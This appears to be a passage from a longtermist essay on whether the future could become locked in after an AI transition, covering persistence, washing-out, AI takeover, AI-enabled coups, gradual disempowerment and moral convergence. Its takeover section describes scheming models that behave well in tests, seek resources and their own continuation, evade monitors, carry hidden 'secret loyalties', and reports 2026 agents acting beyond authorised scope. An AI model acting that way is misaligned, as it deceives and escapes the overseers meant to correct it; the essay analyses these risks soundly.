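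Finnveden and colleagues group the causes of past instability under foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Each of these would be much weaker in a world with a single dominant power, ageless leaders, mature technology and loyal machines. In the blog post *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky adds natural events and governments' limited ability to see what is happening in their own societies. He also points out that elected leaders usually want to improve things. As the room for improvement shrinks, they might become more willing to keep things as they are.

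This reply is strong against an appeal to history alone. The fall of an institution whose founder died is weak evidence about institutions whose founders don't die. But the list of causes comes from historical experience, and an institution lasting a million years might face dangers that no earlier one survived long enough to meet. With a yearly threshold of 1 in 1.4 million, even a very rare danger would matter.

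The economist Robin Hanson objects in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Cities, firms and nations can in principle last for ever, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots", as programmers find when they try to run old programs on new machines.

Software usually rots because the systems around it change and people keep patching it. An institution that controlled its surroundings could avoid much of this by changing them very slowly or by keeping the old machines, though it might then find it harder to respond to unexpected events. Hanson's examples are therefore good evidence that long life is not enough to make an arrangement last, but weaker evidence that an institution would fail if it reset its systems and was willing to stagnate.

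### Competition between societies

A government with complete control at home could still lose a war. Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove, and says an earlier critique on Hanson's blog emphasised the same point. In a world of digital people, governments could still attack one another or threaten to.

Karnofsky gives three reasons why this might stop. The first country to develop advanced AI could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months and take control of the world. The major powers might foresee this and divide up the galaxy under an enforceable agreement. Or settlements in space might be easy to defend. He isn't sure that any of these will happen, and says his thinking about lock-in is underdeveloped.

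Hanson is more doubtful. In Overcoming Bias, he rejects the assumption that one power will take over, since a world of many competing immortals is easy to imagine. He thinks only Bostrom's scenario, in which a single AI system quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined, could even remotely produce such a takeover, and he considers it unlikely. He adds that even a power that dominated the Earth would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so its rule couldn't be eternal. That matters less here because the persistence premise requires far less time.

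Who is right depends partly on the pace of the transition. If technology advanced at ten times the usual speed, a country with a six-month lead would be five years ahead by present standards. That would be a serious military advantage, but probably not enough to subdue a rival with nuclear weapons. A lead of several centuries would require progress much closer to an explosion, for which the evidence is weaker. A slower transition therefore makes Karnofsky's first route less likely, although it might give governments more time to negotiate the second.

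The future could become fixed even if competition continued. Hanson agrees that in a stable universe, competition might eventually favour whichever values were best at surviving and spreading. According to Karnofsky, the earlier critique predicted a population that would grow until its members had to work almost constantly to stay alive. Such a world would be very stable in that important respect, even if individual governments rose and fell.

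Hanson disagrees with MacAskill mainly about how to prevent values from being locked in. MacAskill wants institutions strong enough to limit competition while humanity reflects on its values. Hanson thinks any central power able to do that might itself lock in values permanently, and much sooner than competition would.

### Whether effects wash out

Even if some arrangement lasted, what people do now might have no lasting effect on which one did. This is the *washing-out* objection. Many who accept it make an exception for extinction, which seems obviously permanent.

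MacAskill thinks the exception is less clear than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he considers it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance of aliens settling this part of the universe at roughly 50 per cent. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and its value would depend on whether human civilisation would be better than its replacement. Anyone who makes that judgement can't consistently dismiss all judgements about which human institutions would be better in the long run.

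An effect can last even if society never stops changing. Suppose a society's moral values moved one step up or down every century, decided by a coin toss. A reformer who pushed them up one step would raise the expected position of those values by one step in every later century, even though no particular state of society would last. The effect would disappear only if something brought society back to where it would otherwise have been.

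The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, studies events that do this. Imagine that campaigners persuade a country to grant some group legal rights. A later dictator might abolish those rights. Or, if the campaign had failed, a later generation might have granted them anyway. After either event, the original campaign no longer makes any difference. Tarsney supposes that such events occur at an average rate of r per year, so the chance that an effect has survived for t years is e^(−rt). The expected value of an action is then

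p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much the action raises the probability of the better state and v(t) is how much better that state makes the world at time t.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Work to prevent an existential catastrophe would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion. He deliberately sets that figure low by assuming that all human labour over those thousand years could raise the chance by only one percentage point. He counts the benefits of survival only from the end of the thousand years.

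If civilisation stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life annually, the second grant is worth 0.00012 healthy years for each year its effect lasts. It would match the first grant only if its effect lasted about 83 million years on average, which requires r to be below about 0.000000012. If people instead spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they can reach grows with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about 0.000135, or one such event every 7,400 years.

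These results depend heavily on the other inputs. If $1 million could raise the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system became a hundred times as valuable as it is now, an effect lasting about 170 years on average would be enough even without space settlement. When Tarsney allows for uncertainty about the inputs, preventing catastrophe has the higher expected value. On some plausible views, however, this is largely because of tiny probabilities of enormous benefits, and many people think it is unreasonable to base decisions on those.

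Tarsney's thresholds do not test the persistence premise. With r at 0.000135, an effect would have less than a one in 10⁵⁸ chance of surviving for a million years, yet in his space model the grant would still be worth as much as the health programmes. One can therefore agree with him that longtermism survives the objection and still doubt that anything people do now will last. Tarsney thinks the more plausible worry is that some changes may be capable of lasting, but people may not know which ones or how to protect them.

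### Whether stability is only a matter of time

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that lock-in becomes likely if civilisation survives for long enough. If civilisation had a constant one in 1,000 chance each year of entering a state that never ends, it would have a 63 per cent chance of entering one within 1,000 years and a 99 per cent chance within 5,000. A smaller constant chance would delay lock-in but still make it likely eventually. Karnofsky makes the same point about governments, arguing that a society has to keep avoiding lock-in because a single successful attempt may be enough to make it permanent.

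The argument fails if the yearly chance of entering a stable state falls quickly enough. If it started at one in 1,000 and halved every century, the total chance of ever entering one would be only about 18 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues have a good reply. If stable states are possible now and later become permanently unlikely, something must be keeping them unlikely, such as a lasting safeguard against tyranny, and that safeguard would itself be a stable feature of the world.

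But the argument doesn't establish when stability will arrive or what will cause it. If the yearly chance of stability were one in 100,000 both before and after a singularity, the typical wait would be tens of thousands of years, and the singularity would probably have little to do with the result. A singularity matters to this argument only if it makes the yearly chance much higher. It might do so by giving people ageless machines and very long lives while one group still has a large lead over the rest.

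## Who would control the future afterwards

A lasting order could leave humanity in charge of its future, or only a handful of people, or no people at all. Writers on AI often call the last two outcomes a "loss of control", but people can lose control in more than one way. Full human control over the future has three conditions:

1. Humans make the decisive choices, which are those that lead to one future rather than another.
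2. Many people have a share in those choices.
3. People can still correct their mistakes.

A society can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

| Situation | Humans make the decisive choices | Many people share in them | People can correct mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One immortal dictator rules the world | Yes | No | Only if the dictator agrees |
| Everyone votes for a constitution that machines then enforce for ever | Once | Once | No |
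| A few countries run the world and hold regular elections | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI systems rule against people's wishes | No | No | No |

Humanity only partly meets the conditions today. The industrial revolution came out of millions of separate decisions about looms, mines and wages, and nobody chose it as a whole. The governments that went to war in 1914 mostly expected a short war, but it destroyed three of the empires that had entered it at the start. Markets give everyone with money some influence over what firms produce, but the rich have more than the poor, and nobody chooses the overall result. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and in the United States the president alone can order their use. People are somewhat better at correcting mistakes. The United States repealed Prohibition after 13 years, for example, though no government can bring back an extinct species.

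Humanity has never fully controlled its future. The important questions are whether a singularity would leave people with much less control than they have now, and whether they could ever regain it. AI systems could take power, or a small group could take it with their help. Institutions could also stop depending on people, and people could willingly hand over their decisions.

### AI systems take power

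*Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a founder of the lock-in research group Formation Research, gives the standard account of an AI takeover. An AI system ends up with a goal its makers did not intend. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running and acquires resources, so it comes to seek both. It behaves well during tests so that it will be released, a strategy researchers call *scheming*. Once it has enough freedom to act, it strengthens its position in ways people can't easily reverse.

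Developers could interrupt this process by catching the system in tests before release, inspecting its internal workings for signs of scheming, or restricting what it can do in case it turns out to be hostile. They might also use trusted AI systems to monitor untrusted ones. That works only if the trusted systems don't have the same fault, a problem they share with the backup copies in the last section, which all run the same software.

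Speed makes all these checks harder. If researchers needed two years to understand a dangerous flaw while technology advanced at ten times its present pace, they would finish after 20 years' worth of change. By then, the flawed system might have designed several generations of successors. A slower transition would allow more warnings, and perhaps more failed attempts that people could learn from.

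In 2026, AI agents at more than one company acted outside the scope their developers had authorised. Present safeguards therefore don't reliably confine AI systems, and the early steps of an AI takeover are no longer purely hypothetical. These incidents don't show that the agents were aiming for lasting power or could have kept it. People discovered what had happened, intervened, and were still able to correct it. A permanent loss of control would require systems that people could not stop even after finding out.

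If AI systems did gain that much power, they could keep it by the same means that would protect any institution run by machines. But civilisation could continue without human control. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill thinks the AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation of their own, though this leaves open how good or bad that civilisation would be.

### A small group takes power

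Solving the alignment problem would prevent a takeover by AI systems with aims of their own, but it might help people seize power more easily. An AI system that always obeys its owner would also obey an owner who wanted to overthrow the government.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. The interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) distinguishes three routes. Conspirators could subvert an existing army that relies on AI, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks and balances on their office.

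All three depend on AI doing work that has always needed many people. Suppose a plot requires 1,000 soldiers and officials to cooperate, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If machines reduce the number needed to ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent. Real conspirators don't decide independently, since people are more willing to join a coup that seems to be winning. But the example shows why rulers have had to worry about the loyalty of so many subordinates.

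The plotters might not need to hold office at first. *Here Are The Pathways* describes someone who gains access to the training of a widely used AI system and gives it a *secret loyalty*, a hidden aim to help that person. The system passes its tests because the loyalty affects its behaviour only in particular situations. After governments and companies have installed it in critical infrastructure, the person uses it to seize political control, and then uses AI surveillance to prevent organised dissent. Researchers have already given language models hidden objectives that ordinary conversations rarely reveal. Independent auditors could look for such loyalties before release, but the methods are new.

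Rapid progress would help plotters because it could widen one company's or government's lead over everyone else and would leave legislators little time to decide who may command automated forces. Wiblin's interview lists automated AI research and the speed of improvement among the risk factors. As AI took over the research, fewer employees would know what the most advanced systems could do and be able to warn outsiders.

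A coup in one country would not automatically settle the world's future. MacAskill points out that the new rulers would need either to dominate the world or to keep a stable share of global power. Unless their lead was enormous, a military advantage for defenders over attackers or a permanent treaty might matter more than conquest.

A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* thinks a human coup could give misaligned AI systems an opportunity to take over, so it would be wrong to assume that one kind of takeover becomes less likely as the other becomes more likely. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and couldn't easily use other people to keep those systems under control at the same time. If the systems did hand power back to the plotters, the commenter adds, that would at least be evidence that alignment was working.

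### Institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control even if nobody plotted to take it. People influence institutions openly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply because institutions need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

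People influence the economy mainly through their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want to earn money, and because the customer has earned some too. Past machines took over particular tasks and left other tasks for people. If AI could do almost every task more cheaply, most people would lose their wages, and firms would have much less reason to produce what those people want.

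States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed educated workers and loyal armies often had to offer schooling and political rights. Those that live mainly on oil revenue need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that relying on taxes from AI companies would have the same effect everywhere. Machines could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

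Something similar applies to culture. Harmful ideas have often spread, but ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it. If machines wrote, chose and passed on most of what people read and watched, an idea could keep spreading however much harm it did to humans.

People could begin to lose control of the future through ordinary business decisions. A firm might let AI choose its suppliers and investments because competitors that do so make more money. Young people might stop training for jobs that they expect machines to take, which would give employers another reason to automate. As AI companies grow richer, they could lobby for favourable laws and pay for advertising that changes public attitudes. Governments might worry about the consequences but also fear falling behind other countries.

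Fixing one part of the problem could make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone a generous income, that would replace lost wages, but people would then rely for their income on a state that no longer depended on their work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever but have less and less influence. They compare this with the situation of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before but live within states that others control.

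Relative disempowerment could happen at ordinary rates of growth. Suppose that people direct the whole economy at first, and it grows by 3 per cent a year while the part that serves them grows by only 1 per cent. After a century, a population of the same size would be 2.7 times as rich but would direct only 14 per cent of the economy. After 250 years, it would be 12 times as rich and direct less than 1 per cent.

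No year in this example would look like a crisis. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a process involving many systems, none of which causes a defining event on its own. Humanity could therefore lose control permanently without a singularity. Rejecting the acceleration premise does not rule this out, although a slower change would give people more time to notice it.

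The loss would be permanent because people would lose their means of resisting along with their usefulness. In the past, regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they needed humans to run them. Kulveit and colleagues think an automated state might not have that weakness.

### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this account makes people far too passive, because Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that strengthens the trend towards disempowerment but neglect feedback that would weaken it. People have often fought back against new machines. English textile workers broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to sabotage training data, and the Writers Guild of America demanded limits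 on AI during its 2023 strike. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than earlier protesters were.

Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same course. The European Union has strong employment protections, and the Communist Party of China can restrict AI when it chooses. He imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people whom AI has displaced. The expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheaval before anyone built it, an event he calls a *social singularity*.

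These are good reasons to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable, but they don't show that people would win. The machine-breakers of the 1810s mostly lost. The writers had some bargaining power because film studios still needed scripts, and each advance in AI would reduce it. People would therefore have to win while they were still useful, or secure rights that they could still enforce afterwards.

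Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to defeat those who hold out against automation. This is more convincing for firms than for countries. A firm that costs more to run than its rivals may go bankrupt, but a country can survive for centuries while poorer than its neighbours. Even so, if two economies started at the same size, and an automated country's grew by 6 per cent a year while a cautious country's grew by 2 per cent, the first would be about seven times as large as the second after 50 years. The cautious country might then have to rely on its neighbour's goodwill.

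### People hand over decisions willingly

People might also give up control because AI made better decisions than they did. A minister could first ask an AI for advice on a difficult bill. If the advice proved good, colleagues would start to use it too, and approving its recommendations would become routine. Eventually, the government might save time by letting the system act without approval.

Some evidence supports the middle step. According to *Here Are The Pathways*, studies have found that people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to them. A rule that a human must approve every decision might therefore preserve much less control than it seems to, especially in a war, when the human has only seconds to object.

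A singularity would increase the pressure to delegate. If events moved ten times as fast, a cabinet that met once a week would have ten weeks' worth of developments to consider at each meeting. Ministers who insisted on understanding every decision would often act too late. In a slower transition, they could keep more decisions, but delegating any given one could still be attractive.

A country's reliance on AI to govern might become permanent because nobody remembered how to do without it. If AI drafted its tax laws for 40 years, almost every official who had done the job would have retired. Citizens who suspected a mistake would probably need another AI system to check. They would still have the legal right to take back control but might no longer be able to use it.

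People can follow good advice and still be in control. A patient who always does what a doctor recommends is still in charge if they would notice that the treatment was failing and could find another doctor. Delegation becomes dangerous when people can no longer notice failures or replace the adviser.

### The case that power stays with people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the picture of AI as a separate species that might overpower humanity. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without escaping human direction. They still expect AI to have profound effects, and they say in a later guide in their newsletter of the same name that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

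Their argument begins with the stages between an invention and its effects. Researchers develop a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan gives the example of language models, which led to code editors and then to people making simple apps for themselves. Each stage takes time. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

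People and institutions can influence AI at every stage, because its benefits and most of its dangers depend on how they use it. Self-improvement wouldn't remove this influence. An AI system could redesign its own software, but doing so wouldn't give it a factory, a licence to practise medicine or command of an army. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the technology.

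*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, explains that they disagree with people who fear a takeover mainly because they don't accept that greater capability leads automatically to greater power. A brilliant system with no authority may have less power than a mediocre official. They also think people can control AI without a scientific breakthrough and without first solving the alignment problem.

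They also don't expect human ability to stay the same as machines improve. It depends on tools as well as brains, so better AI can make people more capable. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

They add that predictions about technology have been more reliable than predictions about its social effects. In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted AI's technical progress over the next five years very accurately, but he has conceded that his social predictions were mostly wrong. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly criticise writers who assume that AGI will magically dissolve human institutions.

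### Replies to the normal-technology view

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but is not reassured about the danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI can develop hazardous abilities that even its makers did not expect, which could justify extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan agree in their reply that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company to cause harm. They would rely instead on resilience, with defences spread throughout society.

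They prefer this to restricting who may have powerful AI, and they think rival states can match the best systems within months. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, but AI has no equivalent. If rivals can catch up that quickly, a small group would find it hard to keep a decisive lead, which makes a permanent global coup less likely. But more governments and private groups would then have the means to attempt a coup at home.

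*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, they need not keep resembling those of earlier inventions such as electricity. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's own scenario seems to include machines that think very much as humans do. Such machines would be close to AGI even if people only allowed them to give advice, and the post describes "normal" as an odd word for that.

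Slow adoption of AI is a strong objection to scenarios in which conspirators or a hostile AI system seize power, but a weak one to gradual disempowerment. Conspirators can't use machines to command an army that still relies on human soldiers, and a hostile AI system would face the same difficulty. Military rivalry could shorten the delay but would not remove it. Gradual disempowerment can take a century or two, so the argument for it doesn't assume that AI will spread fast.

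The better answer to gradual disempowerment is that societies can decide to keep people in charge. For example, aviation rules require two pilots on a large airliner, although the autopilot flies most of the journey. An airline can't gain an advantage by removing them, because its competitors must follow the rule too. Laws could protect human judges, commanders and ministers in a similar way. The hard part would be getting rival countries to agree, and keeping the laws in force once the people they protected had less economic power.

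Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their argument to the future that people can usefully prepare for now. They say they don't know what will follow the world they describe, just as nobody at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have predicted computers. Their view could therefore be right about the next few decades and still leave open whether humanity will keep control for a million years.

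### Whether AI could increase human control

People have limited control over the future today partly because they foresee little and struggle to cooperate. AI might help with both. *Here Are The Pathways* collects proposals for tools that would trace where a claim came from, warn governments of approaching dangers and help them negotiate. In one experiment, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model, the "Habermas Machine", to mediate in groups of people who disagreed about political issues, and the groups ended up less divided.

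Better tools could strengthen all three conditions of control. With better forecasts, people might see the consequences of a policy in time to change it. Mediation could give large numbers of people a real part in decisions that only small committees can make now. Reliable inspection might make new treaties possible. For example, several states have promised not to let AI control nuclear weapons, but nobody can check whether they keep that promise because they keep the details of those weapons secret.

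It is uncertain how large these benefits would be. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI can't forecast politics much better than trained teams, it won't give the best-informed governments much more foresight. It could still help everyone else, since few voters or small countries can afford a team of expert forecasters. The experiment on mediation is encouraging, but participants in a study have less reason to deceive one another than governments do when territory or military power is at stake.

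The same tools could also reduce human control. A government that could predict unrest might address people's complaints, or it might arrest the organisers before a protest began. If AI mediated disputes well, people might stop arguing for themselves and accept its compromises. Whether AI would increase human control would depend on who owned the tools and whether people could still reject the results.

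### A government that nobody would dismiss

Suppose an AI system governs the world well. It keeps the peace, cures diseases and explains its decisions honestly. Every five years, everyone votes on whether to dismiss it, and it would obey the result, but the vote never comes close to passing. Have humans lost control?

Who controls the future depends on what people would do if the machine government became worse. In one version of the case, they understand its decisions well enough to notice and would vote it out. They leave most choices to the machine, but they still make the decisive one, which is whether to keep it in power. Many people share equally in that choice, and they can correct a mistake. Their power affects how the future goes even though they never use it.

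In the other version, people could still vote but would have no real control, because they would keep voting for the government whatever it did. Perhaps they rely on it for all their information, or can't imagine running anything without it. It might even have designed them to approve of it, as MacAskill suggests a future dictatorship could do with its citizens.

The election results would be identical in the two versions, so an observer would need other evidence to tell them apart. People might get their news from sources that the AI government didn't run, or replace that government with human officials for one year in every 20 to see whether they could manage without it. If they couldn't, they would learn that the right to dismiss it had become a formality.

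Both versions could count as lock-in under the definition that Finnveden and colleagues use, which requires only that other outcomes have become very unlikely. Lock-in is therefore different from loss of human control. People could remain in control of an arrangement they would never want to change, or lose control of a future that kept changing in ways nobody had chosen.

The first version could also turn into the second without anyone noticing. Suppose that in each 30-year generation, people had a one in 1,000 chance of permanently losing the ability to govern themselves. They would very probably still have it after a century, but the chance that they would still have it after a million years is about one in 300 trillion.

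## Whether the outcome depends on how the transition goes

An arrangement that lasted a million years would still not be a trajectory change if every possible transition led to it. This might happen if everyone reached the same values through careful thought, if competition eliminated all but one kind of society, or if only one set of institutions worked with advanced technology.

### Agreement through reflection

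Many moral disputes are about facts. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may care about the same things and disagree only about what legalisation would do to society. Superintelligent advisers could settle the facts and point out mistakes in reasoning. They might also answer questions that human philosophers have not, since, as Bostrom suggests, human brains may be unsuited to philosophy. If better thinkers would all reach the same conclusions, even a world dictator might eventually learn what a good future contains and create it. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that a surprising number of people who read early drafts held this view.

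For reflection to have this effect, most powerful people would have to reach the same moral view, the view would have to be correct, and they would have to want to act on it. The essay argues against expecting all three:

1. Either some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, or none are.
2. If some are, the truth is probably so far from what people now want that many would ignore it or avoid learning it.
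3. If none are, nothing draws people with different starting points and different ways of reflecting to exactly the same view.
4. So most powerful people probably won't converge on the correct view and act on it.

If no moral claims are true in this sense, the "correct" view for each person is the one they would hold after ideal reflection.

People might ignore a moral truth. Most people would buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspected that, after years of ethical reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. A dictator who feared that a good argument would change his mind could arrange never to hear it.

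The claim about differing views depends on how many things people would have to agree on. Even two utilitarians who both wanted to maximise happiness would need to agree on what happiness is, which physical systems produce it most efficiently and which experiences are best. People's views seem closer today than they are because everyone wants things like health and money, which are useful for almost any purpose, and because people have done little moral reflection so far. Further reflection could widen small differences, just as two people who leave the same spot on headings 10 degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres but 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

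Great wealth might help, because people who could buy everything they wanted for themselves might spend the rest on doing good. The evidence so far is discouraging. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. Some selfish wants also have no limit; a collector, for example, might want to own as many galaxies as possible.

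The premise about moral truth is the weakest, because nobody knows how far such a truth would be from what people want now. If anyone who had a good experience could recognise its goodness, people might find the truth attractive. But reflection takes time and freedom, and a ruler who fixed the world's values early in the transition would prevent it. So even if thoughtful people would all eventually agree, the way the transition goes could determine whether they get the chance.

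### Selection by competition

Competition could make societies alike without any agreement between them. Flight evolved several times in animals because it was useful, and societies might similarly arrive at the same way of organising themselves because it outcompetes the alternatives.

Suppose patient people, who save more, increase their wealth by 3 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. If they start with 1 per cent of the world's wealth, they will own more than half of it after 500 years. The initial distribution would then matter much less than who was patient. Altruists have a reason to save for later generations, so some people hope this process would favour them.

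Competition selects only for traits that help a group grow or survive. Someone who wants to build temples to a god can be as patient as someone who wants to end suffering. Surviving societies might therefore all have the same attitude to saving, while chance determines their religion, politics and treatment of the weak.

A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* objects that ageless rulers with conflicting values might fight one another indefinitely, so natural selection would continue and the future would be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This is a reasonable ground for doubting that any outcome would last, but it gives little support to the idea that different transitions would lead to the same outcome. Natural selection works best on large populations whose members reproduce, vary and die. If there were only ten immortal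 powers, one lucky victory could decide which values spread.

People might also foresee where competition would lead and agree to stop it, and a single world ruler would have no rivals. So even if all futures with continued competition turned out alike, a great deal could still depend on the transition, because it might determine whether competition continues.

### Institutions that follow technology

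The best evidence that technology determines institutions comes from the modern world. Forethought cites the World Values Survey, which finds that people tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as their countries industrialise and then move into knowledge-based work. Most dictatorships now claim to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre two centuries ago. If technology shapes values in this way, AGI might lead to the same institutions whichever country built it first.

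Liberal values may instead have spread because the countries that held them happened to industrialise early and win the major wars. Countries and groups may also have changed under pressure from more powerful ones. In 1890, for example, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

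The division of Korea suggests that technology does not fully determine how a society turns out. In August 1945, two American officers chose the line between the future North and South, whose people shared a language, a culture and much the same technology. Eighty years later, the South is a democracy and the North is a hereditary dictatorship. Someone who thinks technology eventually determines the outcome could reply that the South is also far richer, and that 80 years is too short a time to judge.

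Even if industrialisation did produce liberal institutions, AGI might push every country away from them by ending governments' dependence on their citizens. Every country would then reach the same bad outcome, however the transition went. However, machines that can enforce a constitution can do so whatever it says, so a theocracy, a democracy and a dictatorship could all use them. The technologies that might make institutions last therefore seem to widen the range of possible institutions.

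Each of the three arguments gives a reason to expect some similarity between the outcomes of different transitions, but none shows that all transitions lead to the same outcome. The argument from competition is probably the strongest if many independent powers remain.

### How much good futures differ

Different destinations would matter little if nearly all of them were about equally good. Imagine what Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, call a common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people who are happy and free, no war, very little suffering and a restored natural world. It is tempting to think that no future could be much better. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree, for these reasons:

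1. The value of the future depends on many factors, and failure on one of them can destroy most of it.
2. People could easily get at least one wrong, even in a world where everyone is rich, free and content.
3. So only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that is possible.
4. Civilisation is unlikely to end up in that range unless people aim for it or something else guides them there.

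The treatment of digital minds shows how hard such mistakes may be to avoid. If people own these minds as they now own software, most beings might have far worse lives than they could have had. If people give them the vote, they might soon outnumber human voters and run society, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance. A world of blissful machines with no friendships or knowledge could be nearly ideal or nearly worthless, depending on whether happiness is all that matters.

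Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the first premise with a model that rates each future by multiplying five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. A typical future has a product below 0.01, about 2 per cent of the figure for the best one in a thousand.

The result depends mostly on the choice to multiply the five scores. If a future's value were their average instead, a typical future would be worth 58 per cent as much as the best one in a thousand, which Moorhouse and MacAskill would count as "mostly great". Multiplication is plausible for some factors. For example, a person with good friends, work and health but severe depression may have a life much closer to an ordinary one than to the best. It is less clear that a lack of cultural diversity would spoil an otherwise happy world as much.

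The target is narrower still if value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. A perfect civilisation throughout the Milky Way would then achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Many people would reject the measure for that reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that views with an upper limit on value are usually demanding in other ways, and that some treat even a tiny proportion of suffering as enough to spoil a vast civilisation. They admit that a few views are easier to satisfy, but find those implausible.

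Ord's *Moral Trade* describes exchanges that leave both sides thinking the world is better. Groups with different values might still all get most of what they want through such trades. For example, people who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, and people who want the largest possible happy population could have every other galaxy. If this worked, it would matter less which group was strongest. But trade requires several groups to have some power, and a ruthless group could threaten to create things that the others hate.

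In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that the future, if humanity survives, would on average achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. The possibility of such bargains helped persuade him to raise his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. A future with a low percentage need not be bleak, since even our world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could, as a comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out.

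The significance premise requires only that the possible lasting arrangements differ greatly in value, so the target needn't be as narrow as this. A permanent tyranny would be far worse than a common-sense utopia on almost any moral view, including those on which the utopia could hardly be improved.

### Maxipok and Beckstead's revision

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that utilitarians who don't discount the future should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four" (quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*). He later suggested a rule of thumb, *maxipok*, for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. Under this rule, they should maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe.

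Bostrom argued that because humanity's future could be so large, what matters most is how much of its long-term potential people realise. He reasoned that some actions reduce existential risk by more than a tiny amount, and concluded that we should choose between actions mainly by how much they reduce that risk.

Beckstead accepted the importance of humanity's potential but rejected the last step of Bostrom's argument. Extinction would clearly be a bigger loss than social norms that make the future a millionth worse, but working on the norms could still be better, because extinction may be harder to prevent or may already receive more attention. He therefore proposed judging actions mainly by how they change civilisation's trajectory. Because preventing an existential catastrophe is one way to change the trajectory, he considered his version strictly more plausible than Bostrom's.

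Beckstead's examples of lesser changes include a constitution that unfairly favours some people and is never amended because its opponents never win the large majority required. The future would be permanently worse but not ruined. He thought his revision favoured broad efforts, such as improving education, science and political systems, over plans aimed at one danger. Nobody can predict which small changes will last, so it may be better to improve many things at once.

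Beckstead sent Bostrom his argument before publishing it. Bostrom replied that one can always make a principle more probable by weakening it, until it means only that people should do what is best and is no longer useful. He also pointed out that becoming permanently stuck in a radically inferior state already counts as an existential catastrophe. Their disagreement was therefore about differences smaller than that.

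Bostrom thought existential risk was a more useful concept if likely futures fell sharply into very good and very bad ones than if they varied continuously. He gave two reasons for expecting a sharp division. Extinction is nearly all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilisations might "asymptote to the optimal track", coming ever closer to the best possible course.

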